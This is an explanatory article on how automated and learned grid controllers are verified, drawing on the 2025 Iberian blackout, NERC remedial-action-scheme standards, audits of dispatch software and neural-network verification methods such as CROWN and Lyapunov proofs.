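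In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Following an agreed protocol, operators in Spain and France reconnected lines to strengthen the network, reduced exports to France and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was dipping during the swings. These measures calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the voltage was still within its operating range at this point. A check of the operators' actions against that range would therefore have passed them.

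The collapse followed within minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and voltage rose |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
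| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

The wind and solar plants worsened the rise in voltage because Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, when the grid needed it to absorb more. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

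#### What nobody had verified

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission company, relied on conventional power stations to absorb reactive power and hold the voltage down. Its *The SO presents its report* (2025) describes how the company made its daily calculations "always assuming" that these stations met their obligations. The rules required them to match the requested reactive power at least 75% of the time, but several large generators fell short, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. They faced no financial penalty. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) explains that operators also had no live display of the difference between the reactive power they needed and what they were getting.

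Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power stations. pv magazine reported that Sara Aagesen, Spain's energy minister, also blamed the company's planning. The regulator, CNMC, opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026. The panel did not assign liability. But the assumption was a weakness whoever was at fault, because a live comparison of requested and delivered reactive power would have exposed it.

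Some plant owners had also set their equipment to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. The voltage limit on Spain's main grid was 435 kilovolts, and Bialek notes that transmission voltages stayed below it until 12:33:18, but plants had already started disconnecting by then. Verification failed here, since anyone comparing the plants' settings with the requirement would have found the difference.

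Validation also failed. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, whereas most of Europe uses an upper limit of 420. The rules required some generators to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so the grid and its generators could both comply and still have no safety margin between them.

Small rooftop solar systems added to the uncertainty. Grid companies could not monitor most systems below 1 MW. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed that many systems disconnected as the voltage rose.

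The standard security check did not reveal the danger. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the companies' coordination calculations that morning showed the grid as N-1 secure. Red Eléctrica describes a series of events far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. The calculations could be correct and still miss plants disconnecting one after another at voltages where they should have stayed connected.

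#### Whether anyone could have acted

Operators had almost no chance to intervene once the disconnections began, because only 22 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the moment Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. ENTSO-E found that Spain had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected at 12:32. Connecting more would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to decide on each reactor and switch it manually. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically.

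Automatic defences acted in time, but they were built for a different emergency, a loss of generation. When frequency fell, they disconnected customers. This reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again. According to Power Magazine, the defences worked exactly as designed. Bialek adds that blocking them would not have prevented the blackout.

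Operators had hours of warning earlier in the day. Aagesen said the grid was already unstable at nine in the morning and control centres had been making calls about it. Red Eléctrica had only ten conventional plants available to control voltage, fewer than usual, and had told another to start, but it did not connect in time. Operators might have arranged more voltage support if they had known how little the existing plants would deliver.

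The 2003 and 2025 blackouts therefore needed different remedies. In Ohio, working alarms would have given capable people an hour to prevent the cascade. In Spain, even perfect alarms at 12:32:57 would have come too late for manual switching, and only automatic equipment or checks made beforehand could have helped.

### Operators cause errors too

Operators also make mistakes, which the replacement argument may seem to leave out. In 2003, an engineer forgot to restart the state estimator's automatic runs. In 2025, trained people followed an agreed protocol and pushed the voltage up. Marot and colleagues list ways human judgement goes wrong, including fixing on the first piece of information and favouring evidence that confirms a belief. Experienced operators are quick and usually right, but they can become overconfident and overlook an unusual detail.

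To include this in the formula, let *e* be the chance that an operator turns a sound decision into a harmful one that no later check catches. Operators reduce harm only if *e* is smaller than *p* × (1 − *m*) × *h*, the share of decisions they correct. With the illustrative numbers, this is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.00008, or one in 12,500. An operator who turns more than one sound decision in 12,500 harmful does more harm than good, even if they catch 80% of the errors that reach the control room. If *h* falls to 0.2, the threshold becomes one in 50,000.

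This is a serious objection to keeping a person in the loop for routine decisions. It is strongest where the software is accurate, the machine checks are good and the operator is bored. But the comparison depends on knowing *p* and *m*, which a company can learn only by verifying the software. It also leaves out what operators do when the software has no answer, such as telephoning the factory.

A related objection is that engineers can test software in ways they can't test people. They can run a dispatch program on a thousand past days, change one reading and run it again. An operator would remember the earlier attempt, get tired and perhaps behave differently because someone was watching. When engineers find a fault in software, they can correct it everywhere at once, whereas each new operator has to learn to avoid the same mistake.

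The expert panel supported more automation in some places. It recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, wanted voltage control that acts faster than people can. This is plainly right for a collapse that takes seconds. But the panel also told grid companies to verify generators' protection settings and to investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation, before the same faults contribute to a blackout. The automatic equipment with those settings had been making decisions without an operator for years.

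Software that can be tested may still go untested, or be tested under conditions that don't resemble the real grid. A simulation of 28 April in which every power station absorbed the reactive power it was required to would have repeated Red Eléctrica's assumption and probably its mistake. A software fault can also spread more widely than a human error, because thousands of devices may share the same program or factory setting and respond to a disturbance together.

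Replaying a decision also requires a record of its inputs. After the Iberian blackout, several plant owners had no fault records to give the investigators, according to pv magazine. The investigators could not determine why some of the plants had disconnected. Automatic equipment had made those decisions, and engineers might have been able to repeat them with the right data.

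## How are automated actions verified today, and where does that stop working?

Engineers have long verified automatic grid equipment. They test relays before installing them, check state estimates for readings that don't fit, and review the logic of schemes that disconnect power stations. These methods suit equipment that follows fixed rules, but they work much less well for controllers that learn.

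### Protection relays

A protection relay has a narrow job. It uses current and voltage measurements to detect faults on its part of the grid, and opens a circuit breaker when there is one. Manufacturers verify each model by type testing. In a laboratory, they inject currents and voltages that imitate faults into sample relays, and measure whether the relays trip when they should and how quickly. They also expose the samples to heat, vibration and electrical interference. International standards, mainly the IEC 60255 series, define these tests, so a grid company can buy thousands of relays without repeating all the tests.

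A type test covers the model but not the settings that a company later gives each unit. A relay that trips at 1,000 amps may suit one line and be useless on another that often carries 1,100. Companies therefore restrict who may change settings, and regulators limit which settings are allowed. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), an order from the US energy regulator, approved a rule that requires owners to set certain relays by specific criteria, so that the relays detect faults without disconnecting lines that are only heavily loaded. The Sammis–Star line disconnected in 2003 because its relay responded to high current and low voltage as if there were a fault.

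Neighbouring relays also need compatible settings, so that the relay closest to a fault trips first and a more distant one trips only if the first fails. In a petition for a later standard, NERC proposed that owners maintain this coordination. All of this depends on someone comparing the actual settings with the required ones, which nobody had done for some of the Spanish plants that disconnected too early in 2025.

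### Error alarms in state estimation

A state estimator can check its inputs using the sum of squared differences that it minimises, which measures how well the readings fit together. A large sum means that at least one reading, or the model of the grid, is probably wrong.

In the earlier substation example, the three meters read 40, 35 and 72 MW, and the best fit was 39, 34 and 73 MW. If each meter's typical error is 1 MW, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An alarm set at 3.84, a level that healthy meters would exceed only 5% of the time, would not sound. If the third meter had read 66 MW, the best fit would have moved every reading by 3 MW. The total would have been 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, and the alarm would have sounded.

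This alarm detects disagreement between readings, so it can miss errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose the true values are 40, 35 and 75 MW, but the first and third meters both read 10 MW too high. The readings are then 50, 35 and 85 MW. The first two still add up to the third, so the total disagreement is zero. An attacker who knows the grid model can choose false readings that agree in this way. When the alarm does go off, someone also has to fix the cause, which took MISO most of an afternoon in 2003.

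### Audits of dispatch software in Australia

AEMO's dispatch software runs 288 times a day and can choose from far more combinations of outputs than anyone could test. Independent certifiers and auditors check different parts of the process.

For the assurance report on the national market for the 2024 financial year, which AEMO published, the auditor tested AEMO's controls over the accuracy of its calculations, including those for obtaining third-party certification where appropriate. The auditor did not repeat the calculations or certify the dispatch engine, and took no responsibility for the certifiers' work. AEMO could therefore still pass the audit if a certifier missed a faulty equation.

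AEMO also runs a separate market in Western Australia. The rules there require an audit at least once a year, according to Robinson Bowmaker Paul, the consultancy that did the 2018–19 audit. An earlier auditor, PA Consulting, did one audit of general compliance and another of the market software and AEMO's processes for managing it. Separating the two is useful because a program that was correct when certified can go wrong when someone installs a new version.

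Dispatch software can be certified because it solves a problem written as equations. A certifier can give the same inputs to a second program and compare the answers, even though nobody could list all the answers in advance.

### Remedial action schemes

A relay usually protects one piece of equipment, while a remedial action scheme protects a wider part of the grid. When the scheme detects a particular event, such as the loss of a line, it automatically disconnects generators or customers, or reconfigures the grid, to prevent an overload or a collapse.

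Suppose the hypothetical town with two 100 MW lines has a factory that uses 20 of the town's 120 MW and agrees, for a fee, to lose power whenever a line fails. A scheme that disconnects the factory at once would leave the surviving line with 100 MW, which it can carry. The town could then import all its power for 2,400 euros an hour, instead of paying 3,600 euros with 20 MW coming from the expensive local generator, but it would depend on the scheme working.

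North America's current rules for remedial action schemes took years to arrive. According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC called three earlier standards "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable, although it approved others that applied to the schemes' owners. NERC's board adopted a replacement, PRC-012-2, in May 2016. FERC approved it in September 2017 in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, and NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave companies at least another 36 months. Although engineers already understood the technology well, more than four years passed between adoption and enforcement.

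The text of the standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), sets out these checks:

| Check | Who does it | Deadline or interval |
|---|---|---|
| Review before use | Reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area | Within four months of receiving the documents |
| Re-evaluation against the current grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Functional test | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for a limited-impact scheme |
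| Analysis after the scheme operates, or fails to | Owner | Within 120 days |
| Plan to correct a defect | Owner | Within six months of learning of it |

A limited-impact scheme is one that cannot contribute to a cascade or a similar instability, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate. The parties can agree on different dates for the initial review and for the analysis after an event.

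#### Review before use

An owner may not put a new scheme into service until the reliability coordinator has approved it. The coordinator checks that the scheme's actions fit the events it is meant to handle, that it acts at the right speed and that it doesn't interfere with other schemes. NERC chose the coordinator for this job because the coordinator can see a wide area and is less likely than the owner to have a stake in the scheme.

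The review also covers broken components. Unless the scheme has limited impact, a single fault must not make it destabilise the grid or overload equipment, and must not stop it from giving the required protection. In the town, a sensor that falsely reports a lost line would cut off the factory unnecessarily, but the grid would stay within its limits. A sensor that misses a real loss would leave 120 MW on a line rated at 100 MW, so the company would need a second sensor or some other backup.

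#### Re-evaluation and testing

The five-year re-evaluation is mostly validation, because it checks whether the scheme still suits the grid. If the town's demand grows to 130 MW, the scheme still disconnects the factory as designed, but the surviving line then has to carry 110 MW.

The functional test checks the equipment itself. Engineers run the scheme under controlled conditions, with what NERC calls "known System states and expected results". They may test it in segments, for instance by checking that a line's status reaches the controller and then that the controller sends the right command. If the scheme operates during a real event, that can count as a test of the parts that worked.

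NERC acknowledges that some regions had tested their schemes every year or two, and describes the longer, six-year interval as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk of hidden failures. A component that fails silently at a random time between tests stays broken for three years on average, unless the scheme is needed sooner.

After the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner must help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused any harm. A scheme that responded as designed can still fail this analysis if it left the problem unsolved or caused harm.

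### What these methods take for granted

The town's scheme is simple enough to test completely. Each line is either in service or not, and imports are either above or below 100 MW, which makes eight combinations. The only action is to open the factory's breaker. Engineers can write down the right response to each combination and test all eight.

Real schemes have more inputs, but the method is the same. Like relay testing, it assumes that the logic stays fixed between tests, that engineers know the relevant inputs and the right response to them, and that the scheme has only a few possible actions. Dispatch software does not meet the last assumption because it has an enormous number of possible outputs, but a certifier can use its written equations to check any answer it gives.

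#### A learned controller with frozen weights

It is hard to know how a neural network will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. This is true even if the network can take only a few actions and engineers have fixed its logic by stopping its training and freezing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

If a controller reads 50 measurements, testing every combination of just ten levels of each would take 10⁵⁰ tests, far too many to run. A conventional scheme with 50 inputs has just as many combinations, but engineers can read its logic. If it acts when a flow exceeds 100 MW, they can test it at 99 and 101 MW and be fairly confident about how it behaves at 60 MW. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, so good behaviour at 99 and 101 MW is much weaker evidence of how it will behave at 60 MW, or at 99 MW on a colder day. For most combinations, nobody has written down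 the right response either. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs at once, which is the subject of the next section.

#### A controller that keeps learning

Retraining also removes the fixed logic. Under PRC-012-2, an owner needs a new review when it changes a scheme's logic, unless the change corrects an existing error. Changing a threshold doesn't count as changing the logic. In NERC's example, a scheme becomes active when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Lowering that level to 450 MW needs no new review, but adding a third line for the scheme to monitor does.

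It isn't obvious whether retraining a network is more like adjusting settings or adding new logic. Retraining may change every weight by only a tiny amount, but those changes can alter the network's response to a situation it used to handle well.

If every retraining needs a review, a controller that retrains weekly will have had about 17 more versions by the time a four-month review of the first one ends. If retraining needs no review, the controller could become very different from the approved version before the next five-year evaluation. A company can avoid both problems by freezing the controller between reviews, but then it loses much of the benefit of adapting.

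#### Many controllers at once

Controllers that work as designed and pass their own tests can still cause trouble together if their designs don't allow for each other. Suppose a line is 10 MW over its limit, and two batteries at the far end have separate controllers. Either battery could clear the overload by supplying 10 MW, but both respond, so the flow falls to 10 MW below the limit. Both controllers then detect spare capacity and stop supplying power, and the overload returns.

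PRC-012-2 requires planning coordinators to check that schemes don't interfere with one another or with other protection and control systems. That is manageable for a modest number of schemes with documented logic. France's first 15 zonal controllers make 105 possible pairs, and the 50 more that its regulator wants would raise the number to 2,080. Most pairs are probably too far apart to interfere with each other, but someone has to identify the ones that could.

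Automated controllers can interact even without AI. The Spanish plants that made the voltage rise in 2025 were following simple fixed rules. Learning makes the problem harder because retraining one controller means that neighbouring controllers no longer operate under the conditions in which engineers tested them.

### Do AI systems in energy lack verification?

The evidence supports the common concern that current AI systems in energy largely lack verification when those systems choose actions, but not for every use of AI.

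#### The Idaho report

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on AI in transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write that there is no standardised way to test whether AI is safe to deploy on a grid under all scenarios, which makes certification difficult. They also find no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expect standards to develop more slowly than companies adopt the technology.

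The researchers judge each application's risk by what could happen if it failed or someone attacked it. They put autonomous grid control in their highest risk category and predicting when equipment needs maintenance in the lowest. They base these rankings on their own judgement and warn that the same application could be more or less dangerous at another company.

According to the paper, larger companies often have their own test facilities and build several checks into adopting AI. Some also run "watchdog" programs that monitor an AI system's input data and processing time and raise an alert when something looks wrong. The paper doesn't measure how many companies test their AI systems or how well they do it. Because these tests follow no common standard, it is hard for one company to rely on another's results, whereas buyers of type-tested relays can rely on existing ones.

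Stewart and colleagues recommend running an AI system alongside human operators for some months before letting it act. They suggest that a company could, for example, move to automatic operation once the system's recommendations prove correct 99% of the time. At that rate, a system that decides every 15 minutes would still make about one wrong decision a day. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a slightly expensive dispatch, so the company would also need to know how serious the errors were.

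#### Language models in building energy systems

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They judged none of the systems ready for industry to adopt, three close to ready and 63 suitable only for research. Four of the studies were pilots, and none reported sustained use in normal operation. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation.

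High scores in these studies were often weak evidence of safety. In one study, further training raised a language model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 29.5% to nearly 100% on standard test cases. But the model needed separate training for other types of equipment, and it could name the right fault while giving the wrong cause. Other systems produced models of buildings that ran without errors but could contain the wrong geometry or heating schedules.

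Neubauer and colleagues say in their review that a language model with more than an advisory role would need software that enforces limits, a fixed fallback controller and independent sensors to monitor the model. They also say that current prototypes have none of these, but they later describe one prototype with a defined fallback and another in which a conventional controller enforces limits on a language model's suggestions. It would be fairer to say that such protections are rare and that nobody has shown them working together in normal operation.

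Most of these prototypes also had little power to cause harm. None of the studies gave a language model unsupervised control over equipment where a mistake could directly endanger people. Four let a model issue commands on its own, but only for low-stakes tasks such as keeping occupants comfortable. An overheated office is a much smaller problem than an overloaded transmission line, so researchers had less reason to build elaborate protections. They would need such protections before using the same design on a grid.

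The review is a limited guide to the whole industry because it left out preprints and vendors' unpublished work, and one person classified all the studies. It shows that the published evidence is thin, but vendors may have run tests they never released.

#### Where the claim goes too far

Forecasting is the clearest exception. Soon after six o'clock, a company can compare its forecast of demand for that time with actual demand, and it can do this every day for years. This regularly tests the forecasts, though it doesn't guarantee a good one tomorrow.

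AI that advises an operator is another partial exception, because a person still judges its recommendations. ERCOT, for example, describes machine learning as support that gives operators recommendations in real time. But people tend to trust automated recommendations too readily, which is known as automation bias, so this human check provides less protection than it appears to.

The claim that verification stops working is strongest for learned controllers and language-model agents that act without approval, because there is no agreed test for them and little published evidence about how they behave on working grids. Xinhua's account of the Xinchang pilot, for instance, describes a successful intervention but no test that the system had to pass first.

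### Why verification is missing

Several causes contribute to the gap, and they need different remedies.

A binding standard, PRC-012-2, requires companies to verify remedial action schemes. Stewart and colleagues found no comparable regulation for AI, and they add that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the grid company or the operator is liable for an accident. Regulators' orders to disclose the use of AI don't close this regulatory gap, since a company can disclose a system it has never tested. But the lack of regulation doesn't fully explain the difference in verification, because engineers will test without a legal deadline if they know what to test for. Some regions were testing remedial action schemes every year or two before the standard required a test every six years.

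**Vendor secrecy.** Many companies buy AI inside a larger product and cannot inspect it, and small companies often lack the bargaining power to make a vendor change anything. Neubauer and colleagues add that providers of language models may update them silently, so a company may not be running the version it tested. Secrecy alone need not prevent verification. A laboratory can test a relay whose internal software is secret by injecting a fault and seeing whether the relay trips. Buyers of AI could get some of the same protection by requiring vendors to notify them of every new version and to allow outside testing.

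A laboratory can test a relay because everyone agrees what it should do. There is no such agreement for a "virtual chief dispatcher", which is much harder to specify. Requiring it to keep every line within its limits is not enough, because cutting power to the whole town would meet that requirement. The company also has to specify how much cost, wear on equipment and risk of disconnecting customers is acceptable. It is harder still to write a specification for an agent that a company authorises to pursue a goal instead of choosing from a list of actions.

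Testing on real equipment is expensive because it takes time, staff and access. The review's main example of language-model control in a real building needed an office full of sensors, about seven and a half weeks of operation and cooperative occupants. Simulation is cheaper but less accurate. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracies of simulated grid data at around 10%. On a line rated at 100 MW, an error of that size could hide a 10 MW overload. Small companies can least afford good tests, although several using the same product could share the cost.

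**Sometimes nobody knows the right answer.** This is the hardest cause to remove, because neither more money nor a stricter law would supply the answer. Californian grid companies sometimes cut power in dry, windy weather to keep their lines from starting fires, and Stewart and colleagues describe AI systems that could trigger such cuts when they detect a high risk. If a system cuts power to a town and no fire starts, the cut may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Engineers can inspect the lines afterwards for damage that might have caused sparks, and they can compare many similar days, but they cannot observe what would have happened that day with the power on.

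## Can a learned controller be proved safe before it is used?

A neural network with frozen weights is a long but fixed formula, so mathematical proof can work even when there are too many cases to test. Researchers have proved that some networks stay within some limits on small test grids, but they are still far from proving that a network stays within every limit on a large grid.

### The worst case as a single number

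Let *f* be the controller and *X* the set of grid conditions it has to handle. In condition *x*, the controller makes the decision *f*(*x*), and *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is the amount by which that decision breaks a particular limit, with a separate *g* for each limit. A negative value means the decision stays within the limit with some margin. The task is to find the largest value of *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all *x* in *X*. If that value is zero or less, the controller respects the limit in every condition in *X*.

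In the town with two lines, *x* is the demand and *f*(*x*) is the output the controller chooses for the local generator. The town imports *x* − *f*(*x*), and the N-1 rule caps imports at 100 MW, so *g* is *x* − *f*(*x*) − 100. Suppose demand ranges from 100 to 140 MW and the controller always runs the generator at 30 MW. Tests at 110, 120 and 130 MW give *g* values of −20, −10 and 0, so the controller passes all three. At 140 MW, the town imports 110 MW, which is 10 MW over the limit.

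The tests missed the failure because the largest value they find is only a lower bound on the true worst case. More tests can raise that bound, but proving the controller safe requires an upper bound. A more directed search starts from a test and repeatedly changes the inputs to make the result worse. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that such searches often get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst, so finding no failure this way does not prove that the controller is safe.

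Tests can prove that *g* never exceeds zero if engineers also know how fast *g* can change. Suppose *g* changes by at most 1 MW for each 1 MW change in demand, and tests spaced 2 MW apart all give −1 MW or less. Every demand between two tests is within 1 MW of one of them, so *g* cannot exceed zero there. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to the power supply of electric railways. The method suits systems with few variables, because each extra variable multiplies the number of tests needed.

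### Exact answers from a mixed-integer program

Many of the networks in this research consist of units called ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z*. If *z* is positive, the neuron is on and outputs *z*; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

This makes it possible to rewrite the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. Suppose engineers know that *z* lies between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*. They call the neuron's output *h*, add a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1, and impose four conditions:

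*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *U* × *b*, *h* ≤ *z* − *L* × (1 − *b*)

If *b* is 1, the second and fourth conditions force *h* to equal *z*, so the neuron is on. If *b* is 0, the first and third force *h* to be zero. With every neuron written this way, a solver can find the true worst case and the grid condition that causes it.

Proving a controller safe is difficult because its neurons can be on or off in so many combinations. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most patterns without trying them, but no known method is fast for every network. In Li, Kazi and colleagues' experiments, a mixed-integer solver's running time grew exponentially with the number of on-off variables.

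### Faster bounds and how to tighten them

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods because it calculates only an upper limit on the worst case. The true worst case may be much lower.

A toy network with two neurons shows how it works:

*y* = max(0, 2*x*) + max(0, −*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of each quantity. Here 2*x* lies between −2 and 2, so the first neuron outputs at most 2. −*x* lies between −1 and 1, so the second outputs at most 1. Adding these bounds shows that *y* is at most 3.

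The true maximum is 2, at *x* = 1. The ceiling of 3 is too high because it assumes both neurons reach their maximums at the same input, when the first does so at *x* = 1 and the second at *x* = −1. If the safety limit is 2.5, a ceiling of 3 cannot show whether the output stays within the limit.

Splitting the range of *x* at zero proves that *y* stays within the limit of 2.5. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and *y* is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and *y* is at most 2. So *y* never exceeds 2 anywhere in the range.

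Branch and bound repeats this step. It sets aside each piece of the range that it has proved safe and splits the others again. If the limit were 1.5, no amount of splitting would produce a proof, and testing the network at *x* = 1 would show that it breaks the limit.

The CROWN family of tools starts with better bounds, using a straight line above each neuron's output instead of a plain range. In the toy network, the lines are *x* + 1 and 0.5 − 0.5*x*, which add up to 0.5*x* + 1.5. This sum is never more than 2, so CROWN proves the limit of 2.5 without splitting. This works because both lines are functions of *x*, the input the two neurons share. But at *x* = 0 the combined line is at 1.5 while *y* is zero, and such gaps accumulate in a network with many layers.

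A more advanced version, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes of its lines and also uses branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. The tool searches for a failure, tries one quick pass of bounds, and then splits the problem into pieces, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". A grid company would have to treat "unknown" as a failure to prove safety, even though the controller may be safe.

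### Training a dispatch network for its worst case

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues applied these tools to dispatch in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). AC optimal power flow is the dispatch problem with the full physics of alternating current, including voltages and reactive power. The fastest of the trained networks produced an answer about 60,000 times faster than conventional solvers.

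The researchers trained networks for test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. *X* contained every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. One design predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid. The CROWN tools cannot analyze that program because it repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so the researchers could bound only the generators' limits. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus. Ordinary formulas then give every flow, and the tools can bound every type of limit in the problem.

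Training normally penalises a network for violations in its training examples. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty based on CROWN's ceiling for the whole of *X*. Training can lower this ceiling by adjusting the network's weights, just as it reduces any other error. After training, they used α,β-CROWN to find the lowest ceiling it could prove within 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

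The table shows results for the design that predicts every voltage, first with normal training and then with the added penalty. Voltage violations are fractions of the nominal voltage. One unit of generator output is normally 100 MW in such test grids.

| Grid | Voltage ceiling | Line-flow ceiling | Generator-output ceiling | Cost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 97.2% → 97.2% |
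| 118 buses | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 99.9% → 98.8% |
| 300 buses | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 97.8% → 95.8% |
| 793 buses | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 97.4% → 98.8% |

These are large improvements, but only a ceiling of zero proves that a network respects a limit. The table has only one such ceiling, for line flows on the smallest grid. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, meaning that they calculated a guaranteed ceiling for each. Most of the ceilings are too high for safe operation. On a 400-kilovolt grid, a voltage violation of 0.35 would be 140 kilovolts beyond the limit, whereas Spain's limit in 2025 was only 15 kilovolts above the usual European one.

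A high ceiling doesn't show that a network is dangerous, because the true worst case may be far lower. With normal training, the ceiling on generator output violations on the 793-bus grid was equivalent to 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's load. The worst violation in 5,000 test cases was 75 MW. The true worst case could have been anywhere between those figures. The special training narrowed that range to 76–466 MW.

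Some of the improvement comes from making the network easier to analyse, and the network may not behave better in ordinary conditions. On the 300-bus grid, the worst line overload in the test cases rose from 0.13 to 0.36 even though the guaranteed ceiling fell. The penalty also targets the average violation, which can leave outliers. On the 118-bus grid, it lowered the ceiling on violations to less than 0.5% of the generator's capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but one generator could still violate its limit by almost 11%.

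#### What the guarantees cost

Accuracy in cost fell by at most two percentage points, and on the largest grid it improved. Training on that grid took 28 hours instead of 20.

A more serious problem is that the network's predicted voltages may not match customers' actual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the match at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The ceilings apply to the predicted voltages. If those voltages imply different loads from the real ones, the grid will settle at other voltages, which the ceilings do not cover.

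Giraud and colleagues argue that excessive generator targets matter less, because software can cut them back to the permitted range. This keeps the generators within their own limits, but it also changes the flows on nearby lines, so engineers would have to recalculate the bounds on those flows.

Narrowing the range of loads, *X*, also lowers the upper bounds on violations. For the design that predicts only generator settings, nearly all of the violations that the tools could bound fell close to zero as the range shrank. For the design that predicts every voltage, large upper bounds remained even in very small ranges, because the formulas for power multiply voltages by currents and are hard to bound tightly.

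### Proving that a grid will settle

A dispatch can respect every limit and still be unsafe if a disturbance would make the generators fall out of step. To prove that a system is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. The number is zero at the desired operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If this holds throughout a region that the system cannot leave, the system will return to its operating point from anywhere in it.

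Suppose a controller halves a frequency deviation every second, from 0.2 hertz to 0.1 and then 0.05. The square of the deviation is a Lyapunov function because it keeps falling, from 0.04 to 0.01 to 0.0025. A real grid has many quantities that affect one another, so there may be no obvious formula whose value always falls.

Researchers can train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function, *V*, and then try to prove that it works. If the system moves from state *x* to state *x*′, they have to show that *V*(*x*′) is less than *V*(*x*) for every *x* in the region, except in a tiny area around the operating point. This is another worst-case problem, so α,β-CROWN can handle it. Li, Zhong and colleagues also require the next state to stay inside the area the tool has checked, because the proof does not apply outside it.

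The power-system examples are small. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), Serry, Li and colleagues verified a Lyapunov function for a two-generator system described by four numbers. An older tool had failed to verify the function within seven days.

To reach larger grids, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, built a function like this from nine small neural networks, which they reused for every bus, line and pair of buses of the same type. They sought formal proofs only for small grids, starting with 6 to 15 buses, because the work grows quickly with size. For grids of 50 buses or more they relied on samples, using 100 million for each grid with at least 200 buses. They consider it almost certain that a function that passes both kinds of check would also be valid for medium-sized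 grids. This is reasonable because every grid uses the same nine networks, but it isn't a proof.

Both studies used a neural network as evidence that a grid following fixed equations was stable, so neither proved anything about a learned controller. If the grid had a learned controller, the tool would also have to bound the controller's response at every step.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof checks a controller against a model of the grid, so it can be flawless even if the model is wrong, for example because a database contains an outdated line limit. Simplifications also make the model less accurate. Han and colleagues' equations, for example, ignore the power lost in transmission lines.

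#### Wrong readings

The controller also acts on an estimate of the grid's condition, which may be wrong. Suppose the town's controller generates exactly the minimum the N-1 rule requires, demand minus 100 MW. A proof based on the true demand gives a worst-case violation of zero. But if the demand reading can be 10 MW too low, the controller may see 120 MW when demand is 130 MW. It then generates 20 MW and imports 110 MW, which exceeds the limit by 10 MW.

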